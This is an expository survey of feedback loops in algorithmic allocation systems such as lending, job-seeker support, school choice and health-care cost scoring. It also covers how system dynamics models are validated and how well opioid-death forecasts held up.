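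Rejection may also discourage people from applying again. *Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) presents a lending simulator in which people apply less often after their group has been turned down. This creates a reinforcing loop, because the lender gets no new evidence about who repays in a group that stops applying. Under an equality-of-opportunity policy, between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When the lender instead aimed for equal wealth, nearly everyone got a loan at some point. One version of that policy closed the wealth gap and kept two thirds of the maximum profit.

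That result is a weaker argument for judging lenders by outcomes than it seems, because a borrower who defaults in this simulator loses nothing, so lending more can never make a group poorer. The simulator therefore cannot produce the harm that Liu and colleagues warned about. It is useful for studying people who give up on applying, but of little use for studying people who borrow more than they can repay.

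Most of these multi-round models also don't distinguish a person's measured score from their actual reliability. If repaying one loan raises a borrower's score but not their chance of repaying the next, the lender's profit on the second loan disappears. Liu and colleagues stop after one round for a separate reason. Over longer periods, they say, changes in the wider economy might outweigh the effect of who gets a loan.

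### Which settings change the result

With so many uncertain numbers, it helps to know which ones deserve the effort of measuring. FairSense, the framework that She and colleagues built, runs a model under many combinations of settings. Some are choices that a developer makes, such as the lending rule, and others describe the environment, such as how far a default lowers a score. At each step the population changes at random in response to the system's decision:

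q′ ~ S(q, d)

Here q is the current state of the population, d is the decision, and S gives the probability of each possible next state q′. One simulated history is a trace. FairSense measures how much unfairness, F, grows over a trace of k steps in two ways:

average increase = (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₖ)/k − F₁

maximum increase = largest F − F₁

Because chance affects each trace, FairSense repeats every combination until the average is stable. The rule for stopping after m runs is:

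1.96 × standard deviation / (mean × √m) < 0.05

This means the margin of error is below 5% of the mean. If the standard deviation is a quarter of the mean, that takes 97 runs. The lending simulations needed only about nine per combination, so chance mattered little there. More runs reduce the uncertainty from chance, but not the uncertainty over whether S describes real people.

She and her colleagues then fitted a regression to estimate how much of the variation in the maximum increase came from each setting or pair of settings.

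| | Lending | Opioid risk scoring | Predictive policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations | 768 | 168 | 105 |
| Traces | 6,844 | 1,780 | 2,304 |
| Unfairness measured | Gap in loan approvals between Black and white applicants | Gap in average risk score between men and women | Unequal allocation of hot spots across districts |
| Most influential setting | Lending rule (77%) | Type of statistical model (97%) | Share of crimes found outside hot spots (69%) |
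| Next single setting | Cost of a default to the bank (9%) | Patients' hospital visits (0.6%) | Share of crimes found in hot spots (5%) |

In the opioid case, software gives American doctors a score for each patient's risk of addiction. The simulations assume that patients with high scores get too little pain relief and visit more doctors, and that the extra visits raise their scores. Over the simulations, the average gap between men and women grew from about 0.3% to 2.9%. It grew more with XGBoost, a common type of model, than with a small neural network. In the policing case, finding more crime outside the predicted hot spots reduced the unfairness, as one would expect from the urn model of patrols.

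These percentages depend on the options that She and colleagues tried. In the lending case, a default lowered the score by 16 to 40 points per step, compared with 150 points in Liu's single round. The size of this penalty might have mattered more over a wider range. In the policing case, the researchers varied only the assumptions about crime discovery. They used one prediction model and always 50 hot spots, so the analysis could not have shown that a design choice mattered.

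In lending, profit-seeking came out as fairer in the long run than equality of opportunity, which She and colleagues describe as counterintuitive but consistent with Liu's theory. But their measure subtracts the unfairness at the start. A lender whose approval rates differ between groups by 30 percentage points throughout scores 0, while one whose gap grows from 2 points to 7 scores 5 and so counts as less fair. A profit-seeking lender usually starts with a large gap, which may account for part of its advantage.

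She and colleagues cut the lending analysis from 768 combinations of settings to 33, and from over two hours to six minutes, by choosing combinations so that every pair of settings appeared together at least once. The ranking of influential settings stayed much the same. They did not check the simulations against real outcomes, which they say would be extremely difficult and ethically questionable. Instead, they compared their lending and policing conclusions with those of earlier models. The lending simulation borrows from those models, so its agreement with them is weak evidence that either is right about actual borrowers.

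### Help for job seekers

An employment agency has to decide whether to help the people with the best prospects or the worst, a choice that a lender does not face. *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers* (Scher et al., 2023) simulates an agency that uses a statistical model to predict who will find work quickly. Skills are unevenly distributed between two groups, such as men and women, and the agency can observe only some of these skills, so it can predict more accurately by taking group membership into account. Scher and colleagues compared such a model over time with one that ignores group membership.

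In a simple example, a man and a woman both have a true skill level of 50. The agency cannot see all their skills, and men have more of the hidden ones on average, so it predicts 55 for the man and 45 for the woman. If it helps people with predictions below 50, the woman gets training and the gap between the groups starts to close, which is a balancing loop. If it helps people with predictions above 50 because it expects training to do more for them, the man gets it and the gap widens, which is a reinforcing loop. The Austrian algorithm described earlier reduced support for people with low scores, so it is closer to the reinforcing case.

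Training also has effects outside the agency. If employers have a fixed number of vacancies, the people it helps may just take jobs that others would have got. If a shortage of skills was keeping employers from hiring, more people may find work. Scher and colleagues conclude that measuring the trade-offs between fairness goals correctly requires a careful model of the labour market. Such a model is hard to build because an agency knows far more about its clients than about employers' hiring.

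People may also respond to the rule itself. VentureBeat's *researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* describes a 2020 study that modeled two opposing effects. Being selected can help people become better qualified, but an easier standard can reduce their motivation to improve. Fairness rules helped in that model only when the first effect was stronger. An agency could roughly estimate which effect dominates among its own clients by following people just above and just below its cut-off.

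### Schools that shape their own predictions

Lenders and job seekers react to a system, and the institutions that supply its data can too. *Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) applies the term in its title to any system that decides which options a person sees. Its example is software that helps pupils choose a high school by predicting how well they would do at each one. Wilson and colleagues proposed such a system in 2009, and a focus group in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, tried one called SmartChoice.

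Past pupils' results determine the predictions, which influence how new pupils rank the schools. A matching procedure uses those rankings to assign places, and the assigned pupils produce new results, which inform the next predictions. A school that finds struggling pupils expensive to support can exploit this loop by giving them less help. Their results fall, the software then predicts poor results for similar pupils at that school, and fewer of them apply.

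In a 2023 paper, Ionescu and colleagues proved in an economic model that schools can have an incentive to do this, and found that the loop can increase inequality among pupils. The harm to current pupils is immediate, but the school benefits only when later pupils see the new predictions. That delay might discourage a head teacher who expects to leave in a few years. It would also make the behaviour hard to detect, because the intake would change long after the school cut support.

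Nobody has shown that schools do this, and Ionescu and colleagues say that little is known about it. There is better evidence that people game school allocation in general. Boston changed its matching procedure in 2005 because the old one rewarded families for misreporting their preferences, which favoured parents with the time to work out how. Ionescu and colleagues argue that a diagram of the data flows makes the school loop obvious and might have revealed it long before 2023, though a diagram cannot show how many schools exploit the loop.

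### Spending as a measure of need

The best-documented case from a running system is the American health-care algorithm mentioned earlier, which used the predicted cost of a patient's care to measure need. Many hospitals and insurers use such software to pick patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra nursing, appointments and coordination to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined the algorithm with data on about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at a large academic hospital.

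The cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the marginal patients were equally ill. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Working with the manufacturer, they also found that predicting a mixture of health and cost removed 84% of the bias by their measure.

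These findings about who was ill at a given score are strong evidence of harm in the allocation of care, and they do not depend on a theory about feedback. The long-run loop is an inference. A patient left out of the programme may see fewer specialists, spend less, get a low score again and be left out the following year. If the manufacturer retrained the algorithm on those records, it would again predict low costs for such patients.

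The opposite could also happen, because an untreated illness may end in an expensive emergency admission that would raise the patient's score. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients' costs included less specialist care and surgery but more emergency visits and dialysis, so this balancing loop is plausible. If the programme works, the patients it selects may also spend less and then lose their place, as in the readmission example. To find out which effect is strongest, researchers would have to follow patients on both sides of the cut-off for several years and record their health, spending and later scores, which the study did not do.

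A modeller who included only the reinforcing loop would predict that the gap grows each year. With all three effects, the gap might grow, shrink or stay the same. The measured gap was already large, so the hospital had good reason to fix the algorithm regardless.

### Measuring feedback without naming its causes

All the models so far specify who reacts to what. For inequality in a whole society, this may be hopeless, since wealth, schooling, housing and policing all affect one another and no single institution makes the decisions. Reader and colleagues (2022), in *Models for Understanding and Quantifying Feedback in Societal Systems*, took another approach. They borrowed the proportional-integral-derivative controller, a standard device in engineering that adjusts something like a furnace according to the size, history and rate of change of an error. In their use, the error is a gap between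 groups:

feedback = K_P × current gap + K_I × accumulated past gap + K_D × change in the gap

The three K values are weights the researchers fit to historical data. A large K_P means that further inequality comes mainly from current inequality. A large K_I means that past inequality continues to have an effect, as it might if families inherit the effects of decades of discrimination. The accumulated gap is a stock, and the current gap is the flow that adds to it.

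The main advantage of the method is that it needs only a historical series of the gap and has just three numbers to fit. A modeller does not have to invent a value for the harm each refusal does or guess how quickly people lose trust. The weights also allow rough comparisons between very different systems and can show how a gap might develop if the same forces continue.

The disadvantage is that the equation contains no lender, school or algorithm, so it cannot predict what happens when a bank lowers its threshold. It also cannot separate the effect of an allocation system from the effects of everything else that changed the gap over the same years.

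Even the three weights can be hard to tell apart. If the size of a gap has grown by 5% a year for a very long time, its accumulated past and its yearly change have grown at the same rate, so each of the three terms alone can fit the series perfectly. Suppose the gap is now 100, and a one-off payment cuts it to 50. Ten years later, the gap is back to 81 if growth depends only on its current size, but 107 if growth depends only on the accumulated past, which the payment does not erase. A series that has risen, stalled and fallen gives more information, provided that the forces behind it stayed the same throughout, which they probably did not over several decades of changing laws and institutions.

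## How system dynamics models are tested

A model can reproduce the past even if its causal assumptions are wrong, so system dynamicists check its equations as well as its output. They rarely call a model valid, because the word suggests that somebody has proved it true. They prefer to talk about building confidence in it.

### Confidence instead of proof

Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, argues that no test of a model can be absolute, objective or sufficient on its own. A model has to suit its purpose. A model of household debt over ten years can ignore the rise in borrowing every December, but a bank could not use it to plan how much cash it needs that month.

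Formal statistical tests still require judgement. Economists often use a t-test to decide whether an estimated effect differs from zero. The test assumes that the rest of the equation is right and that the variables are measured without error. Sterman cites work with artificial data in which moderate measurement error made real relationships look statistically insignificant.

Barlas (1994), in *Model Validation in System Dynamics*, also points out that a significance test starts from the hypothesis that the model matches reality, so a bad model can pass because there are too few data to show the difference. Suppose 30% of borrowers default. With records on 20 borrowers, six of whom defaulted, a test at the usual 5% level would not reject a model that predicts 20%. With 20,000 borrowers, it would reject a model that predicts 29%, which is probably accurate enough for any decision about lending.

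Usefulness is a better standard than statistical significance, but it lets a modeller dismiss almost any failure as irrelevant to the model's purpose. In a 2002 lecture, Sterman complained that modellers often choose tests to prove a model right and win over the client. He wanted modellers to look for flaws together with clients and critics, and to publish enough detail for others to rerun the model.

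Barlas sets the stricter standard that a model must produce the "right behavior for the right reasons". If a critic shows that an equation conflicts with known causal relationships, the model fails, however well its output fits the data. Barlas therefore tests the structure first and compares the output with data only afterwards. If the structure fails, the modeller must change it rather than just adjust parameter values until the output fits.

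### Checking the equations

In 1980 Forrester and Peter Senge published a list of 17 tests, grouped into tests of structure, behaviour and policy. Most later lists build on it.

In a boundary test, the modeller checks whether the model calculates everything important to the problem or takes some of it as given. Sterman applies this test to an early version of DICE, economist William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. In its equations, 36% of carbon dioxide emissions never reach the atmosphere, and the rest slowly drain into stores that can absorb any amount. Real oceans and plants fill up and return some carbon to the air, so the model underestimated warming. A later version tracked the carbon.

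For an allocation system, the modeller might ask where rejected applicants go. If they leave the model, it cannot show them borrowing from a more expensive lender or reapplying with a lower score. The test finds a missing feedback loop only if somebody thinks of it, which is one reason to involve the people affected. Sterman says a model's results usually depend more on its boundary than on its exact numbers, but modellers rarely check this.

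The units test is more mechanical and requires both sides of an equation to have the same units. The modeller may not add a meaningless constant to make them match. The test would have caught the missing loan term in the appendix to Martin and colleagues' lending model, because without that term the equation gives a number of people instead of people per year. It misses errors of sign and size. For example, the units still match if a model wrongly has trust in doctors making patients less likely to return instead of more likely.

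Testing a model under extreme conditions can expose other mistakes. Martinez-Moyano (2018), in *A Primer for System Dynamics Modeling and Simulation*, gives the example of a dairy model, which should produce no milk when there are no cows. In a policing model without patrols, officers should discover no crimes, but residents should still report some. A recommender that nobody follows should not change what people buy. A model can pass these tests and still be wrong under ordinary conditions, because many different curves go through the same end points.

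Martinez-Moyano also says that results should never depend on the time step, the interval at which the computer recalculates the model. The modeller can check this by shortening the step and seeing whether the results change. In a model of retraining, though, the time between retrainings is part of the real system, so shortening that too would change the problem being modelled.

### Checking the behaviour

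The most familiar behaviour test checks whether a model reproduces the past. A model of a music service, for example, should start from the first year's listening and generate the later rise in concentration without the modeller feeding in each year's figures. Sterman calls this test necessary but weak, while Martinez-Moyano notes that many clients treat it as powerful proof.

Barlas's *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws* shows that matching past data can be a weak test of a model. Barlas simulated an invented epidemic and treated it as reality. People caught the disease, recovered, were immune for a while and then became susceptible again, so outbreaks returned about every 32 months in a growing population. Barlas then built three models of this epidemic with deliberate mistakes, and all three matched its past closely.

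One model assumed immunity lasts for life, which removes the real cause of the cycles. Barlas still made it produce similar cycles by raising population growth and tuning other numbers, so that births kept supplying new people to infect. Three changes then revealed the mistake.

| Change | Invented reality | Model with lifelong immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recovers | Cases jump, then steadily fall | Cases keep cycling on a rising trend |
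| Fertility falls by half | Growth slows, but the cycles continue | The time between epidemics rises from 35 to 60 months |
| The population stops growing | Cycles continue around a constant level | One epidemic, then none |

Another model replaced births and other sources of growth with a constant inflow of 23 people a month. It passed the sensitivity test because it responded to changes in its parameter values much as the invented reality did. But when nobody recovered, its cases kept rising, whereas cases in the invented reality fell because people who were visibly ill had no children.

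The experiment is good evidence that a model can fit the data closely and still contain a major error. How easily such errors can be found in practice is less clear, because Barlas knew how the invented epidemic would respond to each change. Barlas argues that people can usually predict a system's behaviour more easily in extreme conditions than in normal ones. That seems right for an epidemic from which nobody recovers. Predicting what listeners would do after five years without recommendations is harder, and a platform might have to switch recommendations off for a random group to find out. Even then, models with different structures may pass the same tests.

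Sometimes a model produces behaviour that nobody has noticed in the real system. Until somebody looks for it there, it may just be the result of a mistake in the equations. In Kuhlberg and colleagues' model, for example, a diagnostic algorithm looked better for Black patients when it was worse. Developers could look for this by following up a random sample of the patients who did not return after a missed diagnosis. If they found it, their confidence in the model should rise, though another cause might produce the same pattern.

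### Dividing up the error

When modellers do compare output with data, the size of the error is only part of what they need to know. In his 1983 paper, Sterman recommends statistics devised by the economist Henri Theil, which divide the mean squared error into three parts:

mean squared error = (S̄ − Ā)² + (s_S − s_A)² + 2(1 − r) · s_S · s_A

Here S̄ and Ā are the averages of the simulated and actual series, s_S and s_A are their standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them. The first term, bias, measures how far the model is too high or too low on average. The second, unequal variation, measures how far the model's swings or trend are too large or too small. The third, unequal covariation, measures how far the two series fail to move together from point to point. Dividing each term by the total gives three shares that add up to 1.

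In this example, three models try to reproduce the number of households in debt, in thousands. Each has a mean squared error of 4.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Source of all the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | |
| Model A | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | Bias |
| Model B | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | Unequal variation |
| Model C | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 13 | 12 | 11 | Unequal covariation |

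If all the trends continue to year 17, the true figure will be 23, model A will predict 25, and model B will predict 36. Two models with equal past errors can therefore have very different errors later.

Sterman treats bias and a wrong trend as warnings about the model's assumptions. Unequal covariation is usually less worrying, because it often comes from random noise or from short cycles that the modeller left out on purpose. But in model C, debt falls for four years while actual debt rises, yet all the model's error counts as unequal covariation. The shares therefore cannot replace a graph of the two series, as Sterman also says.

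Sterman applied the statistics to a model of the American economy and its energy supply that starts in 1950. For private investment, the typical error was 11.7%, and 88% of the squared error was unequal covariation. Actual investment rose and fell with the business cycle, which the model deliberately excluded. For energy consumption after conversion losses, the typical error was 9.7%, and 62% of the squared error was unequal variation. Sterman had assumed that 80% of energy survived conversion, but the actual share fell from 88% in 1950 to 70% in 1977. Sterman accepts this error because the model was meant to compare policies, not to forecast. The same defence would be weak for a model of slow harm, where a wrong trend could make a serious problem look minor.

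Sterman also argues that the whole historical record can serve as an out-of-sample test, because system dynamicists usually estimate parameters from interviews, surveys and engineering data instead of fitting them to aggregate historical data. But modellers generally already know how the aggregates changed over time when they choose which feedback loops to include. Data from after they finished the model would give a more independent test.

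### Checking the advice

Policy tests are closest to the purpose of most system dynamics models. One such test changes a rule in the model and compares the result with what happened when a real organisation made the same change. A lender that lowered its credit threshold five years ago could check whether the model predicts the defaults that followed.

Even a correct prediction may not identify the cause. For example, the results of Facebook's trial with borderline nudity fit both a model in which tastes drift and one in which they stay fixed. Such a trial may also be too short to reveal slow effects.

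Another test is whether the recommended policy changes under other plausible assumptions. The one-round lending model described earlier would fail this test, because the best lending rate for the smaller group depends on how far a refusal lowers a credit score. The modeller can learn from this failure what to measure next. The test covers only the assumptions that someone varies.

The most demanding test on Forrester and Senge's list is whether the real system improves when people use the model. Any improvement may take years to appear, and other changes in that time can make the model look better or worse than it is.

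### A fashion recommender, equation by equation

Goodarzi and Canbaz (2025), in *Modeling Bias Evolution in Fashion Recommender Systems*, model how bias develops in software that recommends clothes. Their diagram shows a reinforcing loop: biased recommendations lead to biased clicks, which enter the training data and make later recommendations more biased. They print all 45 equations, so anyone can test the model. The equation for the stock of bias is:

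d(bias)/dt = (inductive bias + popularity bias) × 1.74 / interactions − debiasing

Inductive bias comes from the choices of researchers and developers, and popularity bias favours items that are already popular. In the base run both biases are 1 and debiasing is 0, so the stock has no outflow and its inflow is 3.48 divided by the number of interactions. The amount of bias does not appear on the right-hand side of the stock's equation, so existing bias cannot create more, and the equations lack the reinforcing loop shown in the diagram.

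Interactions start at 10 and rise by about 3.8 a day, however biased or useful the recommendations are. Solving the equation gives approximately:

bias after t days = 1 + 0.905 × ln(1 + 0.384t)

The table compares this with a version that contains the loop, in which the inflow is also multiplied by the current bias.

| Day | 0 | 1 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, printed equations | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
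| Bias, with the loop added | 1.0 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 15.2 | 28.0 |

Goodarzi and Canbaz describe the growth as exponential at first, but in their printed equations it is fastest on day 0 and slows every day after that. More interactions also slow the growth in these equations, although they write that interactions amplify bias.

The units test does not reveal the missing loop because the units match, partly due to a constant called "New Modeling", which equals one interaction and has no obvious counterpart in a real shop. Other numbers are implausible. The average interaction lasts 6,760 days, or more than 18 years, and the first ten interactions generate 624,000 recommendations a day.

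The model also fails in extreme conditions. If nobody uses the recommender, the equation divides by zero and bias grows infinitely fast. If debiasing is set to 1, it removes one unit a day however little bias is left, so the stock of bias falls below zero after about 1.4 days. Goodarzi and Canbaz tested remedies with biases at five times their normal strength. At that strength, fewer than 17 units of bias flow in during 100 days, while an outflow of 1 a day removes 100.

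Their main finding is that inductive bias affects the system's performance more than user bias does. In the model, the quality of new recommendations is a random number between 1 and 5, centred on the current average. With the other settings at 1, its spread (the standard deviation before the limits apply) is:

spread = 2 × interactions × bias / (recommendations × user bias)

Doubling user bias therefore halves the spread immediately, because user bias is in the denominator. Inductive bias feeds a stock in the numerator, so doubling it makes bias accumulate faster, and by day 100 the stock is 6.0 instead of 4.3 and the spread is 38% wider. Goodarzi and Canbaz have no data on how much either kind of bias affects real shoppers, so the relative importance of the two in this model comes from where each appears in the formula.

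The printed equations may not support the finding. The simulation recalculates about every 11 minutes. In the first step, the number of recommendations jumps from 5 to about 4,880, and the spread falls from 4 to about 0.004. Later recommendations have almost the same quality as those in the first step, so one random number almost entirely determines average quality over all 100 days. User bias can change that number, but inductive bias cannot, because the stock of bias starts at 1 either way. So inductive bias should have almost no effect on average quality when the random numbers are the same. Goodarzi and Canbaz changed the random numbers between runs, which might explain the differences they saw. A much shorter time step would average over many draws, so a time-step test would have revealed the problem.

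The equations for bias, interactions and recommendations do not use the random numbers, so changing those numbers could not affect these variables. Their stability is therefore not evidence of robustness, although the paper treats it as such. The model also assumes that any remedy improves quality overall, so the improvement seen in the simulation is less informative.

Goodarzi and Canbaz say that their model remains conceptual until they have checked the direction of each loop and calibrated the model with click records from a real shop, and that it still needs testing under extreme conditions. This is a fair description, but it means that the paper's advice about which biases to tackle first has little support.

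### What published models report

Few modellers make this kind of check possible. *System dynamics modeling for cancer prevention and control* found that only a fraction of studies published their equations, and an earlier review of disease models found the same. None of the 20 studies in *Dynamic Simulation Models of Suicide and Suicide-Related Behaviors* provided their code, and many left out details of their inputs or of how they validated the model.

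Published tests are also scarce. *Application of system dynamics approach in developing health interventions* scored obesity models out of 5 on each of nine criteria. Validation had the lowest average, 1.1, compared with 4.2 for clarity of design. *A systematic review of empirical and simulation studies evaluating the health impact* of transport policies includes ten simulations of whole systems. In six, the researchers did not compare the baseline results with observed or expected outcomes, and in five they did not examine how uncertain inputs affected the results.

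Validation is also often missing outside system dynamics. *A systematic review of mathematical models for soil-transmitted helminthiasis control strategies* covers 42 models for controlling intestinal worms. Only six studies compared predictions with independent data. Another 16 referred to earlier validation of the same or a similar model, and the remaining 20 reported no validation procedure. Just over half included a sensitivity analysis, but only five varied the model's structure.

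Economic models of community health worker programmes are also tested more often by varying their inputs than by validation. *Decision-analytic models in the economic evaluation of community health worker programmes globally* found that 97% of studies included a sensitivity analysis, while 16% reported internal validation, 5% external validation and 11% both. But almost all the dynamic models and simulations of individuals had some validation, so the low figures come mostly from simpler models.

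Even when researchers validate their models often, they may use mainly weak tests. *Mathematical modelling for health systems research* found that nine of 11 papers with agent-based models reported validation, but almost all of this validation compared the model's behaviour with data or expert opinion. All these reviews cover only reported tests. Some teams probably ran others, but readers cannot rely on tests that were never described.

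In *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, Zagonel and Corbet combine Forrester and Senge's 17 tests with a later list of 12 into a list of 24. They quote the system dynamicist George Richardson, who worried that the original 17 were so daunting that many modellers might use none. They therefore sort the tests by the kind of modelling, so that someone who only maps a system does not have to test the map as a forecast.

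They also cite a 2005 study by Wakeland and Hoarfrost, who compared the benefits of different tests with the effort they required. Sensitivity analysis was popular but took a lot of effort for relatively little benefit, while checks of structure, units and boundary gave more benefit for the effort. Wakeland and Hoarfrost acknowledged that their scores were somewhat subjective and could vary a lot between models. The fashion recommender fits their ranking, because comparing the equation for bias with the diagram is enough to find the missing loop without running the model.

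## How well such models have predicted in public health

Published forecasts test a model better than its fit to past data does, because a modeller can adjust a model until it matches the past. Public health is a good place to look for such forecasts because its models often use stocks and flows, which epidemiologists call compartments, and governments count deaths independently of the forecasts. Over a few weeks or months, the better models have been useful. Over several years, the best result has been to predict a change of direction correctly, and the numbers have often been badly wrong.

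### Opioid deaths, 2016 to 2025

*Prevention of Prescription Opioid Misuse and Projected Overdose Deaths* (Chen, Larochelle and colleagues, 2019) divides Americans who use opioids non-medically into three stocks: people who misuse prescription opioids without being addicted, people addicted to prescription opioids, and people who use illicit opioids such as heroin and fentanyl. People enter the model when they start using either kind of opioid, may move from prescription to illicit opioids, and leave by quitting or dying. The paper calibrates the model on data from 2002 to 2015 and runs it to 2025. In the base case, the number of people who start misusing prescription opioids each year stays at its 2015 level, while illicit opioids become deadlier and attract more first-time users until 2020, when both trends level off.

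The model's base case projected 81,700 deaths in 2025 and 700,400 over ten years. The paper plots the other years without printing their values, so the table gives ranges inferred from its text. Base-case deaths are still rising in 2025, so no earlier year exceeds 81,700. They should also be higher than in a second scenario, where fewer people start misusing prescription opioids and deaths peak at 75,400 in 2022.

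| Year | Official count | Base-case projection |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 42,200 | |
| 2017 | 47,600 | |
| 2018 | 46,800 | |
| 2019 | 49,900 | |
| 2020 | 68,600 | |
| 2021 | 80,400 | |
| 2016–2021 together | 335,600 | 373,600 to 392,500 |
| 2022 | 81,800 | 75,400 to 81,700 |
| 2023 | 79,400 | 75,400 to 81,700 |
| 2024 | 54,000 | 75,400 to 81,700 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 44,600 | 81,700 |
| All ten years | 595,300 | 700,400 |

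The official counts come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). *Opioid Overdose Deaths* (2026), from the health policy organisation KFF, gives the figures for 2023 and 2024, and the CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) gives the latest.

The projection was 11% to 17% too high for the first six years, close in 2022 and 2023, and 83% too high in 2025. The actual number of deaths in 2025 was far below the model's 95% interval of 63,600 to 101,700, but the ten-year total was just inside its own interval of 590,200 to 817,100. The total alone might make the model look acceptable, even though it projected rising deaths at the end of a period in which they had almost halved.

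The predictions missed partly because Chen and colleagues had to assume how dangerous illicit drugs would become, rather than calculate it with the model. They assumed the danger would level off in 2020, based on early signs from Massachusetts. But fentanyl kept spreading west, and the pandemic probably made matters worse. Dowell, Nataraj and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* that 260,000 fewer people would have died between 2016 and 2023 if fentanyl's share of overdoses had stayed at its 2016 level.

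The other reason is the number of people at risk. The model projected that the number of illicit users would grow by 61% in ten years. Dowell and colleagues cite surveys in which the number of people with an opioid addiction fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019. They estimate that about 110,000 more people would have died by 2023 if the population at risk had not shrunk. Both estimates are rough because they simply multiply three factors and rely on surveys that miss many drug users. But they suggest that the projection came close in 2022 and 2023 because the model overestimated the number of illicit users and underestimated the risk to each of them, and these errors offset each other.

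Readers had little warning of this from the published interval. Chen and colleagues calibrated the model 1,000 times and took the interval from the spread of results, so it reflects uncertainty about the calibrated numbers but not about the assumption that the drug supply would stop getting deadlier in 2020. When they moved that date to 2025, the ten-year total rose to 1,205,430, far above the top of the interval.

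The paper's policy conclusion was less sensitive to the date. Cutting new prescription misuse by 7.5% or 11.3% a year reduced total deaths by 3.8% or 5.3% in the base case and by 3.0% or 4.3% with the later date, so such prevention looked modestly helpful in both. The death counts cannot confirm this, because nobody observed the same decade with a different rate of new misuse.

### Four states and a randomised trial

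A trial can supply that missing comparison. The HEALing Communities Study randomly assigned 67 communities in Kentucky, Massachusetts, New York and Ohio to start a programme to reduce overdose deaths either immediately or after a wait. The programme expanded addiction treatment, safer prescribing and the supply of naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses. *Reach of Community-Selected Strategies to Reduce Opioid-Related Overdose Deaths* reports that the two groups had similar rates of opioid deaths at the start, 39.9 and 41.0 per 100,000 adults.

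In *Estimated Reductions in Opioid Overdose Deaths With Sustainment of Public Health Interventions* (2023), Chhatwal, Mueller and colleagues extended the earlier model to these four states and simulated the same kinds of measures. They assumed that twice as many people would start treatment with medication, that patients would stay in treatment as long as they do in clinical trials, that new prescription misuse would halve, and that naloxone would cut the death rate by 10%. After two years, simulated deaths were 13% lower in Kentucky, 17% lower in Massachusetts, and 15% lower in New York and Ohio than without the measures.

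Most of that reduction was the 10% from naloxone, which was an input to the model. Safer prescribing added at most 1%. Only the effect of treatment, a reduction of 2% to 7%, depended much on the model's stocks and flows. That effect was small partly because few people were in treatment to begin with. In Kentucky, medication reached an estimated 3.4% of people with an opioid addiction in 2020, so doubling the number who start treatment would still leave most people untreated.

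The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial's main result in 2024, a year after the model came out. The death rate was 9% lower in communities with the programme, with a 95% interval from 24% lower to 9% higher. That interval includes both the 13% to 17% reduction the model predicted and no effect.

The communities also did less than the model assumed, and did it later. *Communities That HEAL Intervention and Mortality Including Polysubstance Overdose Deaths* reports that they chose 806 strategies and carried out 615. Only 235 of these had begun by July 2021, when the comparison year started, according to the main report, whereas in the model everything began in August 2020. If the effect were proportional to the share of the 615 strategies already running, a 15% reduction would shrink to about 6%. This estimate is crude because some strategies reach many more people than others,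 but the trial's interval was too wide to distinguish 6% from 15% anyway. A fairer test would be to rerun the simulation with the treatment and naloxone that people actually received.

The model's forecast without the programme is easier to check. It predicted that, through to 2026, annual deaths would stay roughly level in three states and rise substantially in Ohio. According to KFF, the opioid death rates in Ohio and Massachusetts in 2024 were each 36% below their 2019 levels. Chhatwal and colleagues had assumed that the higher risk of death seen during the pandemic would last until June 2026. As in the national model, the largest error came from a risk that the modellers had fixed in advance.

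### A model with a balancing loop

In 2017 the National Academies advised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates opioid medicines, to base its opioid policy on a model of the whole crisis. *Modeling the evolution of the US opioid crisis for national policy development* (Lim, Stringfellow and colleagues, 2022) presents the resulting model, SOURCE. It follows people aged 12 and over through misuse, addiction, treatment, remission and death. It also calculates how likely people are to start using opioids. That likelihood rises as existing users draw in new ones (a reinforcing loop) and falls as deaths make the drugs seem more dangerous (a balancing loop).

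Lim and colleagues ran three scenarios to 2032, in which the share of the heroin supply containing fentanyl rose from 56% in 2020 to 70%, 81% or nearly 100%. In every scenario, deaths rose for a few years and then fell because fewer people were using heroin and fentanyl. They warned that models that omit these changes in initiation, such as Chen and colleagues' model, might miss the coming peak.

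The projections were right about the peak in deaths. The annual count was highest in 2022, and the monthly death rate peaked in summer 2023, according to *Proportion of Fentanyl Reports in Illicit Drug Seizures and Opioid Mortality*. Dowell and colleagues say the model predicted a peak in 2023. Deaths had been rising steeply when the paper on the model came out in May 2022, so extending the recent trend would have missed the peak. This is good evidence that a balancing loop can improve a forecast several years ahead.

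The fall in deaths is weaker evidence that the model had the right explanation. The monthly death rate fell by nearly half between summer 2023 and autumn 2024. A stock of users built up over many years would not normally shrink that fast just because fewer people start, so the risk to each user probably fell too, though in SOURCE fentanyl's share of the supply was still rising at that point. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* describes evidence that the fentanyl supply was disrupted from late 2023, including lower purity, fewer seizures and shortages reported by people who use drugs. *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* questions whether the disruption was the main cause everywhere, since death rates in some states had peaked as early as 2021. KFF concludes that nobody can identify a single cause.

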